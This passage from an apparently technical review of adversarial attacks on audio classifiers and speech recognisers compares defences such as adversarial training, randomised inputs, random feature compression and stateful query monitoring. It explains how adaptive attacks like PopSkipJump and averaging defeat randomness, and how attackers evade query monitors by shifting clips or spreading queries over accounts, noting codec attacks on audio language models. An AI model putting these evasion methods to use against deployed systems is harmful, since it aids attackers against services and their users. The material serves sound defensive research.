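| ConvNeXt | Adversarial | 0.41 | 57% | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Ordinary | 0.38 | 54% | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| AudioProtoPNet | Adversarial | 0.42 | 57% | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Average precision on unaltered sound rose for both networks, most at a noisy site in the Amazon basin, where AudioProtoPNet went from 0.25 to 0.32. The gain in top-1 accuracy was smaller and less consistent. ConvNeXt's accuracy rose from 50% to 59% at the Amazon site but fell from 61% to 53% at one in the Sierra Nevada. Heinrich and colleagues trained each version five times but tested only the run with the lowest validation loss, so it is unclear how much the results vary by chance.

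The study suggests that adversarial training helps most when the test recordings differ strongly from the training data. Across the seven sites, the rank correlation between that difference and the gain was 0.43, which is weak evidence from so few points. This relationship might still explain why adversarial training helped in this study but reduced accuracy for AudioNet and the environmental sound networks, which were tested on data much like their training data.

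The robustness score is $e^{1-P/P'}$, where $P$ is the average precision on unaltered sound and $P'$ is the precision under attack. Its maximum is 1. If the seven sites are treated as alike, a score of 0.15 means that AudioProtoPNet kept about 35% of its precision under attack, while the ordinary version's score of 0.03 means that it kept about 22%. A model whose score rounds to zero may still have kept up to about 16%.

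Adversarial training helped at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, but both networks' performance collapsed at 0.05, half the limit used in training. The single-step attack used in training probably missed changes that a ten-step attack finds. Heinrich and colleagues had also chosen the training limit based on how it affected performance on unaltered recordings, not resistance to attack.

Adversarial training appeared far more protective against a less direct attack, in which the attacker tried to change the network's embedding, the internal summary of the sound from which it computes its scores, without targeting the label. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, AudioProtoPNet's robustness score rose from 0.02 with ordinary training to 0.56 with adversarial training. But an attacker who wants a wrong label would have no reason to use this attack, because raising the loss directly reduces the same network's score to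 zero.

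## Randomised inputs and attackers who adapt

Data augmentation makes random changes only during training, so the trained classifier gives the same scores every time it receives the same file. A developer can also make the finished system random by having it add fresh noise to each submitted sound, or alter the sound in some other random way, before computing the scores. The spoken "yes" might then score 0.62 on one submission and 0.59 on the next.

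An ordinary user would seldom notice the randomness. But a query-only attacker compares the classifier's answers for nearly identical sounds, and the random variation in those answers can easily be larger than the differences the attacker is trying to measure.

### Noisy scores

In the earlier NES example, adding a noise vector to "yes" gave a margin of 0.406 and subtracting it gave 0.414, a difference of 0.008. Suppose the system's randomness makes the margin vary between submissions with a standard deviation of 0.03. The difference between two margins then has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √2, or about 0.042, which is about five times the difference the attacker wants to measure.

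The attacker can submit each sound $R$ times and average the answers. This multiplies the number of queries by $R$ but divides the random error by only $\sqrt{R}$. The table assumes 25 pairs of sounds per step, as in FAKEBOB.

| Repeats of each sound | Queries per step | Random error in the difference | Chance of getting its sign wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.042 | 43% |
| 25 | 1,250 | 0.008 | 17% |
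| 100 | 5,000 | 0.004 | 3% |

Repeating the same sounds is not the best use of these queries, though. If the attacker tries $m$ noise vectors and repeats each measurement $R$ times, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{m}{d\,(1 + r^2/R)}},$$

where $d$ is the number of audio samples and $r$ is the random error in one difference divided by its typical size, here about 5.3. Without repeats, the randomness makes the cosine about 5.4 times smaller. Repeating everything 29 times brings it back to only 71% of its original value. Spending the same queries on 29 times as many noise vectors restores it completely, because new vectors average out the system's randomness and also cover more directions.

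Each step then takes about 1,450 queries, so a budget of 10,000 allows seven steps instead of 200. Louder test noise would reduce the number of queries per step. Doubling the noise amplitude doubles the difference in margin but leaves the randomness unchanged, so the attacker needs only about eight times as many vectors as without randomised inputs. This works only while the margin changes linearly with the noise.

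White-box attackers also average, using a method called expectation over transformation. At each step they draw the system's random choices $R$ times, compute the exact gradient for each draw and use the mean. This takes computing time but no queries.

### Noisy labels

The problem is different for a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump, where a wrong label can misdirect the binary search. The search takes 21 queries for a one-second clip, and each label rules out half of the remaining range. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about two in three searches contain at least one error. After an early error, the search continues in the wrong half of the range and can't return to the correct one.

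*PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) redesigned the attack for classifiers whose answers vary randomly. It models the chance of getting the true label as an S-shaped curve along the line between the original and the misclassified input. The attacker doesn't know the curve's position, steepness or background error rate, so they keep a probability for each combination of the three. They then submit the blend of the two inputs whose answer should be most informative, and update the probabilities. The search typically stops once ten more queries would save fewer than ten in the next stage.

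In that next stage, the attacker estimates the direction that leads straight across the boundary. If answers flip with probability $\nu$, the formula of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues implies that an equally good estimate takes

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\nu)^2}$$

times as many labels. That is 1.2 times as many at 5%, four times at 25% and 100 times at 45%. PopSkipJump uses the error rate from the search to decide how many labels to collect.

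The table shows the median perturbation for images of handwritten digits when a fixed share of answers is wrong. A smaller perturbation means a more successful attack.

| Wrong answers | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Taking the majority of three answers used more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still did worse at 10%.

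Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also attacked image classifiers that add noise to each image, crop and resize it at random, or switch off random parts of the network. PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as those HopSkipJump found without the defence, and the researchers conclude that these defences add almost no robustness. That conclusion covers only the size of the perturbation. The attack needed more queries, up to a million at high noise levels, so an attacker who can make far fewer might still fail.

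Much of PopSkipJump's efficiency comes from using far louder test noise than HopSkipJump does. Louder noise would also help an audio attacker, because it survives rounding to 16 bits. But the published setting depends on the size of the input. For a one-second clip, it would make the test noise larger than the candidate's distance from the original, so the attacker would have to find a smaller value.

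### Testing 22 transformations

The most thorough tests on audio come from Chen and colleagues, who tried 22 ways of altering a recording before a speaker-recognition system labels it. Nine are random, of which one adds noise and eight compress the features. The other 13 alter a given recording in the same way every time, by rounding, smoothing, filtering or lossy compression such as MP3.

Chen and colleagues first made adversarial recordings for the i-vector system without any defence, then added each transformation and tested the recordings again. Several transformations seemed effective. Adding noise raised accuracy under a 100-step white-box attack from 0% to 81.2%, and rounding each sample's integer value to a multiple of 512 raised it to 67.2%. On unaltered speech, adding noise lowered accuracy from 99.8% to 89.2%, and rounding lowered it to 86.8%.

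An attacker who queries a real service would be better prepared, because the service applies its defence to every query. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with adaptive attacks. The query-only attackers queried the defended system. White-box attackers averaged over any randomness in the defence. For rounding and compression, which block gradients, they ran the real transformation but computed the gradient as though it left the sound unchanged.

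| Transformation | Adaptive white-box attacks | Adaptive query-only attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Evaded it | Weakened it |
| Smoothing, downsampling and filtering | Evaded them | Mostly weakened them |
| Compression at a constant bit rate | Mostly failed, or needed much louder changes | Weakened it |
| Compression at a variable bit rate | Evaded it | Did worse than without adapting |
| Added noise | Evaded it by averaging | Mostly failed, except for Kenansville |
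| Random feature compression | Evaded it by averaging | Mostly failed |

Which kind of compression defends better depends on the attack. Variable-bit-rate compression changes the sound little, so a white-box attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient and lose little. Constant-bit-rate compression changes the sound much more, so ignoring it doesn't work. But constant-rate AAC was the easier target for FAKEBOB, with accuracy falling from 76.4% to 23.1% when the attack queried the defended system. Chen and colleagues think that the variable bit rate makes the scores change too unevenly for NES to estimate a useful gradient.

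Random transformations defended against FAKEBOB and SirenAttack for the reason in the NES example. In FAKEBOB the randomness obscured the differences between scores, and in SirenAttack it distorted the ranking of the swarm's positions. Neither attack compensated by averaging repeated answers or increasing its query budget. The results therefore show that randomness defeats these attacks at their usual settings, but not how many queries an attack designed for random answers would need. Chen and colleagues suggest trying NATTACK, a query-only method that has beaten randomised defences on images.

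The earlier *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) combined added noise with a vocoder, a network that rebuilds speech from its acoustic features. Under adaptive white-box attacks, accuracy averaged 93%, compared with 52% without the defence. Chen and colleagues object that these attacks did not average properly over the random noise, and so made the defence look stronger than it was.

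### Random feature compression

The defence that did best in combination with adversarial training was Chen and colleagues' own method, feature compression. It works on the table of features that the system computes from the recording:

1. Choose how many windows to keep. At a ratio of 0.2, the 61 windows of the spoken "yes" become 13.
2. Pick that many windows at random as starting centres.
3. Group the windows with k-means, which assigns each window to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
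4. Replace each group with its average and pass the shorter table to the network.

Different starting centres can produce different groups, so the same recording can produce different tables. The order of the averages can also change each time. Speaker recognition can tolerate a changing order because a voice sounds much the same throughout a recording. A keyword classifier probably couldn't, since the order of sounds distinguishes one word from another. A variant called warped k-means keeps the windows in order.

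Chen and colleagues built several of the transformations into AudioNet and trained each version adversarially. The table shows accuracy on the same 2,887 recordings as before. When the model was random, the white-box attack averaged over 50 random draws at each step.

| AudioNet version | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | FAKEBOB | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 95.67% | 53.83% | 85.63% | 0.03% |
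| With rounding | 95.74% | 64.08% | 79.84% | 0.31% |
| With median smoothing | 92.76% | 44.13% | 76.38% | 0.17% |
| With added noise | 95.57% | 59.22% | 94.69% | 39.80% |
| With random feature compression | 97.81% | 85.50% | 98.08% | 39.94% |

Some transformations, such as median smoothing, made the model easier to attack. With random feature compression, FAKEBOB did no measurable damage. Accuracy under the attack was 98.08%, slightly higher than on unaltered speech, but the difference is only about eight recordings and is probably due to chance.

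Kenansville still made the model misclassify about 60% of recordings. Randomness helped because Kenansville uses binary search, and a single label changed by the randomness can send the search in the wrong direction. But Kenansville tries only 30 candidates, so an attacker could submit each one 25 times and take the majority label, which would use only 750 queries.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of randomness during training from those of randomness during use. The model with random feature compression was trained on many random versions of each recording, which Chen and colleagues compare to data augmentation. That may explain why its accuracy on unaltered speech rose by two percentage points. Fixing the starting centres after training would show how much of the protection remains without random answers.

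### The hundredfold rise in cost

Chen and colleagues report that random feature compression increased the computation needed for an attack by two orders of magnitude. They measured this with white-box PGD on 1,000 of the recordings. They increased the number of random draws over which the attack averaged gradients at each step, up to 300, and accuracy stopped falling at about 275. A 100-step attack would therefore need about 27,500 gradient computations, compared with 100 against adversarial training alone.

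Tuning also made the attack much stronger. With 50 draws and the usual step size, random feature compression was almost 32 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training alone. With 275 draws and smaller steps, its accuracy fell to 60.62%. Adversarial training alone scored 47.0% under a similarly tuned attack, so the gap shrank to less than 14 points.

The two attacks succeeded at different rates, so the ratio of gradients per success differs from 275. Counting every wrong label as a success, the attacker computed about 190 gradients per success against adversarial training alone and 70,000 against the combined defence, about 370 times as many. An attacker willing to accept a lower success rate could use fewer draws. At 100 gradients a second, computing the full 27,500 would take less than five minutes.

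We can't tell from this result how many queries a query-only attacker would need, because that attacker has to estimate the gradient as well as average out the randomness. An attacker may also need louder noise to beat the defence. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no perturbation limit, fooled the combined defence nearly every time at a high confidence setting, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell to 15.6 dB.

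### From a costlier attack to a safer system

Suppose a developer shows that a new version of a classifier makes an attack take ten times as many queries. For this to make the system safer in practice, three other things have to be true:

- The cost rises for the best attack available, and not only for the one the developer tested.
- The attacker has a limited number of queries, or someone notices them.
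- The attacker has no cheaper route, such as a transfer attack or another kind of change to the sound.

### Whether the best attack costs more

A defence can defeat one attack and barely affect another. When 5% of answers were wrong, HopSkipJump's perturbations became nearly four times as large, while PopSkipJump's stayed the same size. Hiding confidence scores has a similar effect. Zheng and colleagues point out that providers can easily do this and that legitimate users may not need the scores. Hiding them stops FAKEBOB completely, but not the same paper's attack, Occam, which needs only the final decision.

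An adaptive attack can still be weak, although developers can argue that it is a reasonable standard because nobody can test every possible attack. Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) found this for speech transcription in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*. They passed recordings through neural codecs, networks that compress sound by replacing its internal representation with entries from learned lists called codebooks. Each further codebook encodes what the previous ones missed, so using fewer removes more detail, possibly including the perturbation.

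The codec worked well against white-box attackers who ignored it. At a perturbation limit of 0.001, the transcriber Whisper got 38.5% of words wrong without a codec and 9 to 11% wrong with one. Prescott and colleagues then tried the standard adaptive attack, which computes gradients as though the codec left the sound unchanged. Even at a limit of 0.005, the error rate was only about 7%, compared with 77% for an undefended Whisper.

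Prescott and colleagues suspected that the attack was failing to optimise, and wrote a better one. It replaces the choice of the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all entries, which has a gradient. The weights concentrate on the nearest entry as the attack runs, and the final test uses the real codec. The new attack caused considerably more errors when the codec used few or a moderate number of codebooks, and largely removed the apparent advantage of a moderate number. They did not tune it for each codec, so a still stronger attack may exist.

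A failed adaptive attack is therefore more convincing evidence for a defence if the researchers show that the attack made progress on its objective and that more steps, more draws and different step sizes did not help. The white-box tests of random feature compression come close to this standard, but the FAKEBOB tests do not, because they used only one budget against the random model.

### Whether anyone limits or notices the queries

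Query-only attacks submit unusually similar sounds. Two of FAKEBOB's trial sounds in the same step differ by about 0.0014 per sample, whereas two unrelated recordings at a typical speech level differ by about 0.14. A service that keeps recent submissions could look for such near-duplicates.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a simple rule in which the service stores a user's last $k$ queries and raises an alarm if the average distance between the next query and the stored ones falls below a threshold. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) instead uses a neural network trained to recognise similar queries. The paper reports that this detector easily caught the leading query-only attacks of the time and remained effective against query blinding, a general strategy the paper introduces for evading such monitors.

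Neither paper is about audio, and tests of query monitoring on audio classifiers are hard to find. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that attacks on transcribers are easy to detect when they send many very similar queries. They give this as their reason for avoiding queries, but they don't cite a measured detection rate.

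Attackers can also disguise audio queries in simple ways. Shifting a clip by a few milliseconds changes nearly every sample without changing what a listener hears, so a monitor that compares waveforms would miss the similarity. Comparing features that small shifts barely affect would be better, though it might flag a user who repeats a command every day. Attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts.

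Monitoring and randomness should work well together, since randomness forces the attacker to send more similar sounds, which gives the monitor more to detect. Neither a monitor nor a query limit helps when the model runs on a device the attacker owns. *Kenansville* also tests a detector that needs no query history. The detector transcribes the first half of a recording separately and checks whether the words match the full transcript. This check can't be used on a classifier that returns one label per clip, because there is no partial transcript to compare.

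### Whether there is a cheaper route

A transfer attack avoids both the query limit and the monitor. Fang and colleagues made adversarial recordings using several substitute transcribers of different designs, without querying their targets. They mixed a quiet synthetic recording of the command they wanted transcribed into other audio, then refined the result on each substitute in turn. All of their attacks on four online transcription services succeeded, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 21.9 dB. By their count, earlier attacks of this kind had succeeded about 30 to 50% of the time.

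These targets were transcribers, so the results may not apply to classifiers. Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between sound-event classifiers, but this is weak evidence that a classifier is safe, because the examples were very quiet and each was made using a single substitute model.

Attackers can also train a generator in advance. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, trained one to alter a recording's representation inside a neural codec. It produces a targeted adversarial recording in under 7 milliseconds, with success rates of up to 99% against audio classifiers and speaker-verification systems. That time excludes training, but the attacker can reuse the trained generator for every recording they make.

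Compression is also a weaker defence when attackers alter the codec's representation of the sound instead of the waveform. A codec discards many small changes to the waveform but preserves its own representation, so changes made there survive compression. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes such an attack on language models that accept audio, and argues that lossy compression is better seen as something to attack than as a defence.

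Attacks that alter the audio in a different way can need even fewer queries. Against AudioNet with adversarial training alone, Kenansville needed at most 30 queries per success, while FAKEBOB needed more than 500,000. Adding random feature compression stopped FAKEBOB almost entirely, but an attacker who doesn't mind loud distortion could use Kenansville, which still needed only about 50.

A developer might reasonably discount attacks that make loud changes if people hear the recordings, as in a public broadcast, because listeners would notice. This reasoning is less convincing for an automated phone line that checks a caller's voice with nobody listening.

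In *DOMPTEUR*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) accepted that nobody can limit how much a real attacker changes the audio, since the attacker could simply play a recording of the desired command. They instead tried to make attacks audible by removing sounds that people can't hear, along with frequencies outside the main range of speech, and training a transcriber on what was left. White-box attackers who knew about the filtering and had no perturbation limit still succeeded, but had to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. In a test with 355 participants, listeners could easily tell the altered recordings from ordinary ones. With very aggressive filtering, Eisenhofer and colleagues found no adversarial examples, but the transcriber also became less accurate on ordinary speech.
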